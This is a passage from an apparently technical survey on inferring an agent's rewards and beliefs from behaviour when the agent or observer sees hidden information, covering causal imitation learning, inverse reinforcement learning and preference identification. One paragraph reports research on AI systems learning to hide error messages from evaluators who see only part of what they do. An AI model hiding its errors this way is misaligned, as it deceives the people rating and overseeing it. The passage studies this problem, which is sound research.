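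The test may also lead a government that wants to win it to pass up the best policies. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would achieve. A government could get half by tossing a coin, since the average of two positive payoffs is at least half of the larger one.

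## Learning a reward from an expert who sees more than the learner

The studies of judges, exporters and voters tried to find out what people value and know. Someone who wants a machine to take over a task may not need to learn all of this, because the machine only has to do the task as well as the person it replaces. Imitation learning is the problem of working out how to act from records of an expert's behaviour that don't include the reward.

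There are two main ways to learn from an expert. Behavioural cloning copies how often the expert takes each action for each value of the recorded inputs. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then looks for the policy that maximises it. Both usually assume that the learner records everything the expert uses.

### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

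Bareinboim and colleagues give an example where a learner can match an expert but can't find out what the expert is rewarded for. A driver chooses X, which is 1 for accelerating and 0 otherwise, and accelerates 90% of the time because of random errors in operating the car. The distance to the next car, Y, equals X in this simplified model. The reward is αY, and the learner doesn't know α.

The driver's average reward is 0.9α. A learner that accelerates at random 90% of the time also gets 0.9α, so it matches the driver whatever α is. But the records would be the same whether α were 1 or −1, so the learner can't tell from them whether accelerating is good or bad. If the learner knew that α was positive, it could do better than the driver by always accelerating. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore outperform the expert, provided the learner already knows something about the form of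 the reward.

Matching works here because the driver's errors affect the reward only through the driver's action. It can fail when the reward depends on something the expert sees and the learner doesn't. Suppose the car in front slows down a quarter of the time, and the driver sees this and brakes exactly when it happens. Failing to brake when necessary reduces the reward by 20, and braking unnecessarily reduces it by 1. If the records don't show when the front car slows down, a learner sees only that the driver brakes 25% of the time.

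| Policy | How often it brakes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 25%, when the front car slows | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 25%, at random | 3.94 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Never | 5 |
| Constant braking | Always | 0.75 |

With standard inverse reinforcement learning, we would infer that the driver prefers keeping speed, because the driver does so three times as often as braking. A learner that maximises this reward never brakes. But a learner that can't see the front car's deceleration does best by braking all the time. The records don't show that this policy is best, because a driver who considered unnecessary braking the more serious mistake would have behaved identically. Even constant braking does worse than the driver, so no learner with these inputs could match the driver's performance.

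### A test for whether imitation is possible

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show how to tell from a causal diagram whether a learner can match an expert. Their example is a learner that watches drone footage of traffic. Z stands for the speeds and positions of the cars, L for the tail light of the car in front, X for the driver's acceleration and Y for the reward, which is not on record. The driver sees the tail light and the drone doesn't. Here are two possible diagrams:

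```
Fails:    Z → L,  Z → X,  L → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y,  L → Y
Passes:   Z → L,  Z → X,  L → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y
```

One applies the test by deleting every arrow that leaves X, then looking for routes between X and Y, following the remaining arrows in either direction. The learner may block routes by holding some of its inputs fixed. Fixing a variable blocks a route through it, unless the route's arrows on both sides point into it. Such a route is already blocked, and fixing the variable or one of its effects opens it. The learner passes if fixing some set of its inputs blocks every route.

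In the first diagram, the route X ← L → Y remains open, because the learner can't hold the tail light fixed without seeing it. In the second, the tail light influences the driver but doesn't directly affect the reward. Every remaining route goes through Z, so holding Z fixed blocks them all.

When a set Z passes, the learner should copy how often the expert takes each action at each value of Z. To see why this works, compare the two distributions of the reward:

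```
Expert:    P(y)           =  sum over z and x of  P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)
Learner:   P(y | do(π))   =  sum over z and x of  P(z) · π(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)
```

With all the routes blocked, P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), so setting π(x | z) to P(x | z) makes the two lines identical. The learner doesn't need to calculate P(y | x, z), so the reward can be missing from the records.

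Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no set of inputs passes, then in some model with the same diagram no policy available to the learner matches the expert's performance. For the first diagram, let Z and L be independent fair coins, and let the reward be 1 when an odd number of X, Z and L equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The driver sees Z and L and always picks the X that earns a reward of 1. At each value of Z, the driver chooses each action half the time. A learner that copies these frequencies averages 0.5, as does any other policy based on Z. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the driver is indifferent, although the driver strictly prefers one action every time.

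Some diagrams pass even though the private input strongly affects the reward. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who responds to car horns, which a learner without a microphone can't hear. The learner can work out what the driver heard if it has cameras facing in all directions and what they show determines whether a horn sounds. Without the side cameras, the learner's average reward in their example falls from 1 to 0.5.

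Extra inputs can also do harm. In a simulation based on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added an input W, the braking of a car on the left, which depended on the tail light L and the weather. The weather also affected the reward Y. Using W opens the route X ← L → W ← weather → Y, which is otherwise blocked. The sum of absolute differences in probability between the learner's and the driver's reward distributions was 0.0018 for the learner that ignored W and 0.2937 for the learner that used all its inputs.

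A learner that fails the test may still succeed if it uses the actual probabilities in the records as well as the diagram. Suppose the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable S, and the learner can work out how the action affects S. It then needs only a policy that makes each value of S as common as it was under the expert. If S equals 1 in 70% of the records, and would equal 1 in 40% of cases under action 0 and 80% under action 1, the learner should choose action 1 75% of the time, because 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7. (The formulas that Zhang and colleagues print for this case swap the two actions. A learner using them would choose action 1 25% of the time, and S would equal 1 in only 50% of cases.) In a simulation with images of handwritten digits, this approach reduced the distance from the expert's rewards from 0.1900 to 0.0634.

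However, knowing the effects of actions is not enough to imitate the expert. In the two-strain infection example, a learner may know that each treatment cures half the patients, but it still can't match the doctor, who sees the test result and cures everyone.

### Several decisions in a row

When an expert makes several decisions, a mistake in one can affect the inputs for the next. Kumor and colleagues extend the test by working backwards from the last decision. At each step, they redraw the diagram so that all later decisions depend only on the inputs the learner's policy uses. The current decision passes if the learner can block every route to the reward in the redrawn diagram, or if the decision no longer affects the reward. They prove that a learner can match the expert in every model with a given diagram exactly when some choice of inputs makes all the decisions pass.

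The second way of passing allows a later decision to repair an earlier one. Suppose an expert sees a coin and sets X₁ equal to it. A recorded variable W copies X₁, and the expert then sets X₂ equal to W. The reward is 1 if X₂ matches the coin. The learner can't see the coin when it chooses X₁, but it learns the coin's value from a variable Z before it chooses X₂.

If the learner copies the expert's habit of following W, it repeats its own first guess and succeeds half the time, whereas if it follows Z, it always succeeds, whatever its first guess. W and Z are always equal in the expert's records, so both policies fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, and the learner needs the diagram to tell them apart.

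Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams to see how much these mistakes matter in less contrived cases. For a diagram with a repairable first decision, the average difference between the expert's reward and the learner's was 0.04% when the learner used the inputs selected by the test, and 0.26% when it used everything available. For a diagram that fails the test, the difference was 0.19%. These errors are small compared with the examples where a learner's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, which use functions that make any mismatch reduce the reward as much as possible. When a diagram fails the test, the learner has no guarantee of matching the expert, but it may still come close.

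### Mazes with wind and tremors

The test requires the learner to know the causal diagram, and the calculation becomes impractical for tasks with thousands of steps. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, apply the test to a short window of time steps and use the result throughout the task. They prove that this works if hidden and recorded influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and the same causal structure repeats at every step.

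Experiments with simulated robots in mazes tested this. In one, a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze in a wind that the records omit. The expert sees which way the ant is facing, but the learner gets only a compass that the wind disturbs. The learner may associate the compass reading with the expert's turns, and that association no longer holds when the wind changes. Under the test, the learner should ignore the compass. In a harder task, a humanoid robot walks through a maze during earth tremors, and a vibration sensor plays the same role as the compass.

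The table shows how often each learner reached the goal, first with all recorded inputs and then with only the selected ones. SQIL and IQ-Learn are methods related to inverse reinforcement learning. SQIL rewards the learner for reproducing the expert's transitions. IQ-Learn estimates the long-term value of each action, and these estimates imply a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning: all, selected | SQIL: all, selected | IQ-Learn: all, selected |
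|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0%, 77.9% | 0%, 90.7% | 0%, 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0%, 39.8% | 0%, 45.0% | 0%, 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4%, 10.4% | 0.1%, 24.7% | 2.4%, 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0%, 8.0% | 0%, 8.0% | 0%, 3.0% |

Leaving out the compass has a very large effect in the ant mazes. The effect is much less clear in the large humanoid maze, where even the expert usually fails and the standard errors for cloning are between 2 and 3 percentage points. Tagor and colleagues describe the learners with all inputs as failing on every task, but cloning with all inputs did about as well as the expert in the large humanoid maze.

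All these results come from mazes where the distribution of the wind or tremors had changed since the expert's demonstrations. Before the change, learners with all inputs did about as well as the others, and sometimes better, because the compass helped to predict the expert's actions. A developer who tested only under the original conditions would not have noticed the problem. The strict condition for imitation did not hold, because the ant's direction remained hidden and matters for reaching the goal. The learners still succeeded because their other inputs contained enough information to navigate.

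### Worst-case guarantees

In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues study what a learner can guarantee when hidden variables may affect the expert's actions, the rewards and the next state. A Markov decision process, the usual setting of inverse reinforcement learning, has states, actions and rewards. The learner sees the state, but the expert also sees something the learner does not.

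Ruan and colleagues apply the bounds on treatments to the average reward and the probability of each next state, for each action in each state. They prove that if the expert takes each action some of the time, there is a model that fits the records but under which every policy the learner could follow does worse than the expert. No learner can therefore guarantee the expert's performance without further assumptions.

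For example, patients of the doctor with the 60% and 30% recovery rates recover 45% of the time overall. In the worst case, only 30% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 1, and only 15% if everyone got treatment 0. Mixing the treatments gives a recovery rate between those two, so a learner can't guarantee more than 30%, which is below the doctor's 45%.

The learner may be able to do better than the expert over many steps if the hidden variable affects the rewards but not the movement between states. Suppose there are two states, good and bad. The reward is zero in the bad state and averages an unknown positive amount r in the good one, whichever action the expert takes. In each state, the expert stays 90% of the time and moves to the other state 10% of the time, so it spends half its time in each and averages 0.5r per step. A learner can move to the good state and stay there.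 Staying might earn it nothing on the 10% of occasions when the expert would have left, but it still averages at least 0.9r per step once it arrives.

Ruan and colleagues look for such policies by choosing the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the expert. If that worst-case shortfall is zero or less, the learner is certain to do at least as well as the expert. This is possible in the example because the expert wastes half the time in the bad state. If the expert were already in the best state as often as possible, and used private information to choose between actions there, the learner would have no such room for improvement. Ruan and colleagues also give a method for the opposite case, where hidden variables affect movement between states but not the rewards.

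### Noise that neither side sees

The expert may also be affected by disturbances that nobody sees or records. Daqian Shao and colleagues distinguish these from the expert's private inputs, because a learner should try to recover what the expert responds to without copying the effects of the disturbances.

Suppose a driver corrects half of any drift from the centre of the lane, and gusts of wind push both the car and the steering wheel. Let the drift s have a variance of 1, and let the steering be −0.5s plus the gust's effect. If that effect has a covariance of 0.3 with the drift, a learner that regresses steering on drift gets a coefficient of −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so it would correct only a fifth of the drift instead of the half the driver intends.

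Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of the trajectory as an instrument, a variable related to the current state but not to the current noise. If gusts last two seconds, the drift from five seconds ago can't depend on the current gust. Suppose this earlier drift has a covariance of 0.4 with the current drift and −0.2 with the current steering. The driver's true response to drift is then −0.2/0.4 = −0.5.

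To account for private inputs as well, the learner bases its actions on the recent history instead of the current state alone. For example, a car's recent movements may show that the driver has seen ice. The method requires the noise to fade within a known time, and the trajectory from before that period to remain informative about the present. If gusts lasted as long as the car's drift, there would be no suitable instrument. The learner also can't recover a private input that leaves no trace in the history, however well it removes the noise.

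### Could missing observations explain poor choices?

An expert may also look incompetent because the records omit something. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. Benac and colleagues instead trust the doctors more than the records, conclude that a variable is missing, and ask how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' choices look optimal.

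They add a set of numbers z for each patient, which adjusts the rewards of the actions. In a recorded condition x, the reward for action a is

reward(x, a) = shared reward(x, a) + sum over k of closeness(x, point k) · z(k, a)

The points are typical conditions spread across the data, so each number changes the reward of one action for patients in similar conditions. The measure of missing information is the sum of the absolute values of a patient's numbers, averaged over all patients. A patient's numbers stay the same throughout treatment and count only once, even if they affect many decisions.

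The program first uses only the records to find the shared reward that best explains everyone's treatment. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for small values of z that explain the remaining decisions. The program can't multiply z by an adjustable weight. If z had such a weight, the program could halve every value of z and double the weight without changing the reward, so the size of z would be meaningless.

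The blood pressure example shows that the measure depends on the chosen settings. In Benac and colleagues' model, the odds of choosing one action over another are exp(gap/0.3), where the gap is their difference in value. If we treat each patient as a single decision with one point, the shared reward favours B by 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33, which reproduces the 75% of patients who get B. To make every doctor's actual choice 99% likely, the gap has to be 0.3 × ln 99 = 1.38 in favour of that choice. This requires an adjustment of 1.71 for patients who got A and 1.05 for those who got B, or about 1.2 on average. If we require only 90%, the average is about 0.5. The measure therefore has no natural unit, and comparisons make sense only if the settings stay the same.

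The score also doesn't show whether anything is missing. Doctors who picked A at random for 25% of patients would produce the same records and the same score of 1.2. If the doctors are close to optimal, an adjustment of at least this size is needed. The score doesn't cover private information that never changes a decision.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, where they knew what was missing. The records contained only the agent's position, but a hidden variable determined whether it should turn left or right at certain places. The average size of z was 1.2 when the agent made one such choice, 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two choices, and 2.7 when two independent variables controlled one choice each. The adjustments were concentrated near the places where the agent had to choose. At those places, the model's accuracy in predicting actions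 rose from 68% to nearly 100% in the simplest task.

The next test used a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, with 30 monthly decisions for each patient and some of the variables hidden from the program. The final test used records of 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure, taken from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Doctors could give these patients fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

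| Recorded variables | Correct predictions without z | Correct predictions with z | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour: all but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
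| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In both settings, hiding useful variables increased the size of z. Hiding weak predictors in the intensive-care data hardly changed it, so its size reflects more than the number of hidden variables. In the simulator, z was also largest around the months when the standard method made the most mistakes. With time as the only input, these months were 3, 9 and 22.

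The remaining 5.63 in the full intensive-care data is harder to interpret. Benac and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used bedside assessments and other information missing from the database. But z changes the reward separately for each patient, so it can just as well represent differences in doctors' priorities, hospital habits or mistakes.

The rise in correct predictions to about 90% doesn't settle the question either. The program used 30 points and four actions, which gives each patient 120 adjustable numbers. The data contain about 100,000 hourly decisions, or around 59 per patient. The penalty on z keeps most of the numbers small, but the program chooses them after seeing the same decisions they are meant to account for. Benac and colleagues compare their 90% with 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but methods that don't adjust the reward for each patient face a much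 harder problem.

A hospital could still use the measure to compare ways of keeping records. If adding a nurse's assessment to the database made z much smaller, the assessment would probably be related to what doctors act on. A large z would also be a reason to allow for confounding when training a treatment program on those records.

### When the agent sees less than the observer

The opposite mistake is to assume that the agent knew everything in the records. Suppose 30% of patients with a fever have a bacterial infection, and a doctor gives every patient with a fever antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. An observer who has the results sees the doctor treating viral infections with a useless drug, and may infer that the doctor likes prescribing antibiotics for their own sake.

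The doctor's choice makes sense given what the doctor knew. If antibiotics gain G units of utility for a bacterial infection and lose C for a viral one, treating everyone is optimal when 0.3G ≥ 0.7C. So the observer can infer only that the doctor thinks G is at least 2.3 times C. As with the judge who didn't know about defendants' convictions, the optimality constraint applies only to the patients as a group.

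Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents that see only part of the state. In their method, the observer explains each action using the agent's beliefs at the time rather than the true state. The observer must therefore know what the agent could see and how it updated its beliefs.

The problem also arises when people rate the behaviour of AI systems and developers train the systems to get better ratings. Leon Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who see only part of what a system does. If a system hides an error message, an evaluator may give it the same rating as a system that made no error. A learning method that assumes the evaluator saw everything will then infer that the evaluator doesn't mind hidden errors, and will train the system to hide them. Lang and colleagues show that a learner with a correct model of what evaluators see and believe can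 sometimes identify their preferences, up to an added constant. In other cases, several preferences fit the ratings even when the model is correct.

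## Data and assumptions that change the width of the bounds

An observer can narrow the bounds by collecting more data or making stronger assumptions. It can help to watch the agent in several environments, to have cases assigned to judges almost at random, or to see the earlier part of a driver's trajectory. Other methods need data that ordinary records never contain, such as the agent's ranking of interventions nobody could carry out. Which method is worth using depends on what the observer doesn't know, because a method that uncovers an agent's private information can leave its preferences as uncertain as before.

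### Preferences over interventions

Ordinary records show which of the few available actions an agent took. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, imagine much richer data, in which the agent ranks every possible intervention on the variables in a model. The ranking includes conditional interventions, such as "if the patient is resistant, give the drug, otherwise do nothing". The conditions can refer to background variables, which interventions can't change.

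Indifference in such a ranking reveals beliefs. Suppose we tell a doctor about a resistant patient who went untreated and died, then ask the doctor to compare giving this patient the drug with giving the drug *and* making sure that the patient survives. A doctor who cares about survival and is indifferent between the two must think that the drug alone would have saved the patient.

Halpern and Piermont prove that a structural causal model, a probability distribution over its background variables and a utility function can explain the ranking as expected utility maximisation if and only if it meets five conditions:

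- Take two equally long lists of actions that, in every situation, call for the same interventions the same number of times. The agent doesn't strictly prefer every action in one list to its counterpart in the other.
- Given the background variables, the agent has no doubt about the values of the other variables.
- For every intervention and every other variable, the agent treats some value of that variable as the result.
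- Fixing variables at the values they already had changes nothing else.
- Causes don't form loops.

The causal model is unique, apart from background values the agent considers impossible, if and only if exactly one value passes the indifference test each time. This is a stricter version of the third condition. If the doctor is also indifferent between giving the drug and giving it while making sure the patient dies, both outcomes pass, and we can't tell what the doctor thinks the drug does. The doctor in the opening example cares about survival but still fails the stricter condition, because blood pressure has no effect on survival once the treatment is fixed. The doctor's ranking therefore doesn't reveal what the doctor thinks causes high blood pressure.

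The theorem identifies the equations uniquely but not the probabilities, because utility can depend on the background variables and so the trade-off between probability and utility remains. If illness were a background variable, for example, doctors A and B would rank every intervention identically. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that behaviour reveals an agent's utility function and beliefs, which is right only up to this trade-off. Assuming that background variables don't matter to the agent in themselves would remove the trade-off, but this assumption is much like Savage's convention and has the same weakness.

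The main difficulty is getting the data. The model in the opening example has three variables besides its four background variables, and an intervention can leave each of the three alone or fix it at 0 or 1. That makes 27 interventions, and a conditional action can pick a different one for each of 128 combinations of values. No doctor can carry out some of these interventions, such as making a patient survive, so the observer would have to rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

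In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) instead has the agent choose an intervention that fixes some of the variables, then bet money on the rest. Suppose the doctor's bets imply a survival rate of 25% when everyone gets the drug and 40% when nobody does, with blood pressure fixed at the same value in both cases. The doctor then treats the drug as having a causal effect on survival. Under Schenone's axioms, exactly one causal diagram fits the agent's beliefs.

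Bets can reveal the probabilities held even by a doctor who doesn't care whether patients survive, as long as the doctor wants the money. But they reveal less about what the doctor values, and they give the right probabilities only if a dollar is worth the same to the doctor in every state. Schenone's axioms are rules for a good statistical model, and Schenone regards whether people follow them as a separate question.

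The observer can use ordinary choices instead of the rankings, but then has to make strong assumptions about the agent's preferences and competence. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a result by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen for an agent that controls one variable and cares about one outcome. The result assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent is more likely to choose better actions, following a logit rule. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes in fitting its diagram to the data, and that no variable in the diagram has two causes that are unconnected to each other. Under these assumptions, choices from a single dataset narrow the diagram down to a group of diagrams that yield the same predictions.

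### Choices from many menus

When an agent has private inputs, the observer needs a different kind of data. In *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016), Jay Lu studies an agent that sees a private signal and then chooses from a menu of options. The observer doesn't see the signal, so the agent's choices look random. Lu proves that the observer can identify the agent's private information from how often the agent chooses each option across enough different menus.

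Suppose, for example, that for each defendant we let the judge who decides on release choose between a ticket that pays a prize if the defendant reoffends and a lottery that pays the same prize with probability q. A judge who wants the prize takes the ticket when they think the defendant's risk is above q. If the judge takes the ticket for 18% of defendants when q is 0.3, then the judge assigns a risk above 0.3 to 18% of defendants. Repeating this for every q gives the whole distribution of the risks the judge assigns.

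Knowing that distribution makes some predictions exact. When the judge's threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the records of releases and reoffending showed only that the new release rate was between 70% and 92%. With the answers from the tickets, we would know that it was 82%.

The method is hard to use in practice because the court can settle the bets only by releasing every defendant in the study, and because the judge must pay the same attention to each case whichever options are on the menu.

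Even knowing all of the judge's information may not reveal the judge's preferences. The judge described earlier can pick out harmless defendants but can't tell the others apart. The tickets would show that this judge sees just two levels of risk, 0 and 0.83, but any threshold between them would still explain the releases.

We could find the threshold by asking the judge to compare sources of evidence. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that a finite number of such comparisons identifies which beliefs make each action optimal. Suppose one report separates defendants with a 10% risk from those with a 30% risk, and another lumps them together at 20%. The first report is more useful only to a judge who would release the lower-risk group and detain the higher-risk group, so a judge who prefers it must have a threshold between 10% and 30%.

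If the judge also sees no benefit in separating risks of 0% from 20%, or 20% from 100%, the threshold must be exactly 0.2. Whitmeyer proves that rankings alone never determine the scale of the utilities, but that a few statements about *how much* better one source of evidence is than another identify the utilities up to amounts that don't depend on the action. These results assume that the judge values evidence only for its effect on decisions, so a judge who dislikes long reports or is curious would give misleading answers.

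### Many goals and many environments

When the agent is a machine, the observer can sometimes set its goal and then needs to infer only its beliefs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well across a wide enough range of distributional shifts must have learned, at least implicitly, a causal model of the relevant variables.

The medical system shows how choices in many environments can reveal such a model. We know that it prefers treatment 1 by 0.2 in the original environment, but not what gap g it expects once a second drug fixes blood pressure at 1. Suppose we tell the system that a share q of patients take the second drug, and ask it to pick one treatment for everybody. Its preference gap is then

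0.2 × (1 − q) + g × q

If the system's subjective model is B, g is −0.4, and the system switches to treatment 0 once q passes one third. The switching point therefore reveals the size of g as well as its sign. If its subjective model is A, g is 0.6 and the system never switches, so to find a switching point we would have to mix in another environment where treatment 0 is better.

We have to test the agent under the same shift for which we wanted to predict its choices. This is still worthwhile if the causal model recovered from the tests also predicts choices under untested shifts, but that is not guaranteed if the agent does badly in the test environments.

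The later theorem by Richens and colleagues uses many goals in one environment instead. Cifuentes (2026) summarizes the proof, which works like a series of bets, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Suppose a treatment cures an ill patient with probability 0.3. We ask the agent to treat an ill patient 100 times, and its first action selects whether its goal is to get at most k recoveries or more than k. An agent that knows the probability chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. This switch shows that the agent's estimate of the probability is near 0.3.

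The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't randomise. For every goal with up to n stages, it must also achieve at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success. The observer can then recover any transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

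For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 201 stages, that is about 0.05.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent only partly observes. For agents that randomise in a fully observed environment, the guaranteed error in the same example rises to about 0.07, and δ must be below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half of the better option's chance of success, yet an observer learns nothing from its tosses. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. The original proof requires it to succeed at a number of goals that grows doubly exponentially with n, but with simpler goals the number grows only exponentially.

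These results don't help an observer who is unsure what the agent wants, because they require the agent to pursue whatever goal we give it. An agent with its own objective might choose its first action for other reasons. The probabilities that the agent's choices reveal also describe only the current environment, so they don't cover a shift that changes the outcomes of its actions.

### Asking the agent

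Asking people what they believe may be easier than inferring it from their choices. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should collect people's subjective probabilities instead of assuming what people expect. Researchers can use such data to replace an assumption about beliefs or to test it.

No bet on the patient's health can tell Doctors A and B apart, but if we ask them for the probability of illness, an honest Doctor A will answer 50% and an honest Doctor B 25%. Similarly, if a judge told us the risk of each defendant, we would learn the private information behind each decision. We could then find the judge's threshold by comparing the riskiest defendants released with the safest ones detained.

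An agent's reports may not match its choices. Doctor B loses nothing by answering 50%. Paying for accurate answers wouldn't help, because the payment would be another bet on the patient's health, and Doctor B would do best by reporting 50%. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an observer could ask a language model which action would be best after an intervention, but they caution that the answer may not match what the model does.

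Ambuehl and Huang (2025) tested how coherent people's causal beliefs are, using a system of three yes-or-no variables that subjects had interacted with for 100 rounds. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* reports that the answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting weighted average of causal diagrams than random answers would be. Random answers are a weak benchmark, since anyone who paid attention should do better, and a substantial part of the variation remained unexplained.

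The form of the question mattered too. The subjects' lists of probabilities predicted their choices well, but the causal diagrams the same people drew predicted neither their choices nor their probabilities. But a list gets unmanageably long as variables are added, and it can draw attention to causes that people had never considered.

Free descriptions are harder still to interpret. In a study discussed in the same review, Peter Andre and colleagues asked people to explain a rise in inflation and had two research assistants turn each answer into a diagram. The assistants produced identical diagrams for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the other's was identical only 21% of the time. An observer who wants to predict choices should therefore ask for probabilities and check them against some actual choices.

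### Limits on confounding

When better data are unavailable, the observer can assume that hidden variables distort its inferences only to a limited extent. Bellot and colleagues consider *partial unconfoundedness*, an assumption about causes that neither the agent nor the observer sees. Suppose the records contain a variable W, such as whether the patient exercises. Under this assumption, among patients with the same W and treatment, those whose blood pressure was already at z do exactly as well as the whole group would if a drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at z.

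The utility the agent expects after the shift is then

E[Y | do(z, d)] = sum over w of P_d(Y=1 | w, z) · P(w | do(z, d))

The success rates on the right have been recorded. The only unknown is how common each value of W will be after the shift, which must be between P_d(w, z) and P_d(w, z) + 1 − P_d(z).

In the medical example, treatment 1 cures every patient who already has Z = 1, so if such patients appear at both values of W, the assumption implies that treatment 1 would cure everybody after the shift. Treatment 0 cures half of these patients. In the best case for treatment 0, W separates the patients it cures from those it doesn't, and the 60% of patients whose blood pressure changes all join the group it cures, for a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 therefore rises from −0.4 to 0.2, and the observer can rule out treatment 0. If the second drug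 also can't affect W, the share of patients at each value of W stays the same, and the gap is identified.

This one assumption brings a large gain and an equally large risk. It excludes both of the models that made the example difficult, since treatment 1 doesn't cure everyone after the shift in either model. If the system's subjective model is actually model B, the system will choose treatment 0, which the observer has just ruled out. Even if the assumption is true of the world, the system has to believe it, and grounding doesn't ensure that. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the system that the assumption holds.

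For private inputs, a *sensitivity model* limits how strongly the agent's choices can be related to how patients would do. One version, based on work by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, sets the limit with a number Λ of at least 1. Learning whether a patient would recover with a given treatment can change the odds that the patient got that treatment by at most a factor of Λ. By Bayes' rule, the share of patients who would recover with that treatment is then between 1/Λ and Λ times as large among those who didn't get it as among those who did. The same bounds apply to the share who wouldn't recover.

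Take the doctor who gives each treatment half the time, with recovery rates of 60% and 30%. If Λ is 2, the patients who got treatment 0 would have recovered with treatment 1 at least 30% of the time, which is half of 60%. At least 20% of them would not have recovered, which is half of 40%, so their recovery rate would have been at most 80%. Doing the same for the other group gives the average gap:

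| Λ | Treatment 1 for those who got 0 | Treatment 0 for those who got 1 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 40–73% | 20–45% | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| 2 | 30–80% | 15–60% | 0 to 0.48 |
| 3 | 20–87% | 10–77% | −0.13 to 0.53 |
| No limit | 0–100% | 0–100% | −0.35 to 0.65 |

The records don't determine Λ, so analysts usually use such a model to find how large Λ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Here, the conclusion that treatment 1 is better on average holds if Λ is below 2.

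But that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the doctor chooses well. Under the optimality constraint, at most 30% of the patients who got treatment 0 would have recovered with treatment 1, half the rate among patients who got treatment 1, so Λ must be at least 2. Any limit tight enough to show that treatment 1 is better on average therefore implies that the doctor is making mistakes or wants something other than recovery. Sensitivity models suit agents whose choices are only loosely related to what works, which excludes skilled agents.

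In the opening example, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, but only 5% of the others would have survived had they taken it, so the true Λ is about 15. An observer who assumed that Λ was at most 2 would conclude that the drug raises average survival by at least 14 percentage points, when in fact it lowers survival by 15.

### Agents that are only roughly right

Some assumptions are too strong to believe and need loosening. Grounding requires the agent to be exactly right about every decision, including those it never takes. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They have never skipped a day, so nothing they see contradicts the belief. An observer who assumed the tribe was grounded would predict that it would stop as soon as the ritual became a nuisance.

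Bellot and colleagues replace grounding with *approximate grounding*, under which the agent's distribution of outcomes for each decision lies within a distance δ of the true one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. They report that with δ = 0.1, the minimum gaps in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

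These figures come from trying random distributions near the true one, which can miss the worst case. The exact values are easy to find. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 is

P_1(z, Y=1) + P_0(z, Y=0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1

and each probability can be 0.1 lower in the agent's model, which gives −0.6. For treatment 0, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0. Only the first can fall, so the minimum is −0.9.

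An error of δ widens the bounds by at most 2δ when there is no context. The error can be larger within a small group of patients, because δ limits the error only across the whole population. If an age group makes up 9% of patients, an agent within 0.1 of the truth could be wrong about every patient in that group.

If the agent also ignores differences in utility of up to λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the minimum gap is above λ, rather than zero. This changes what the observer can predict from the bounds on the gap, but not the bounds themselves.

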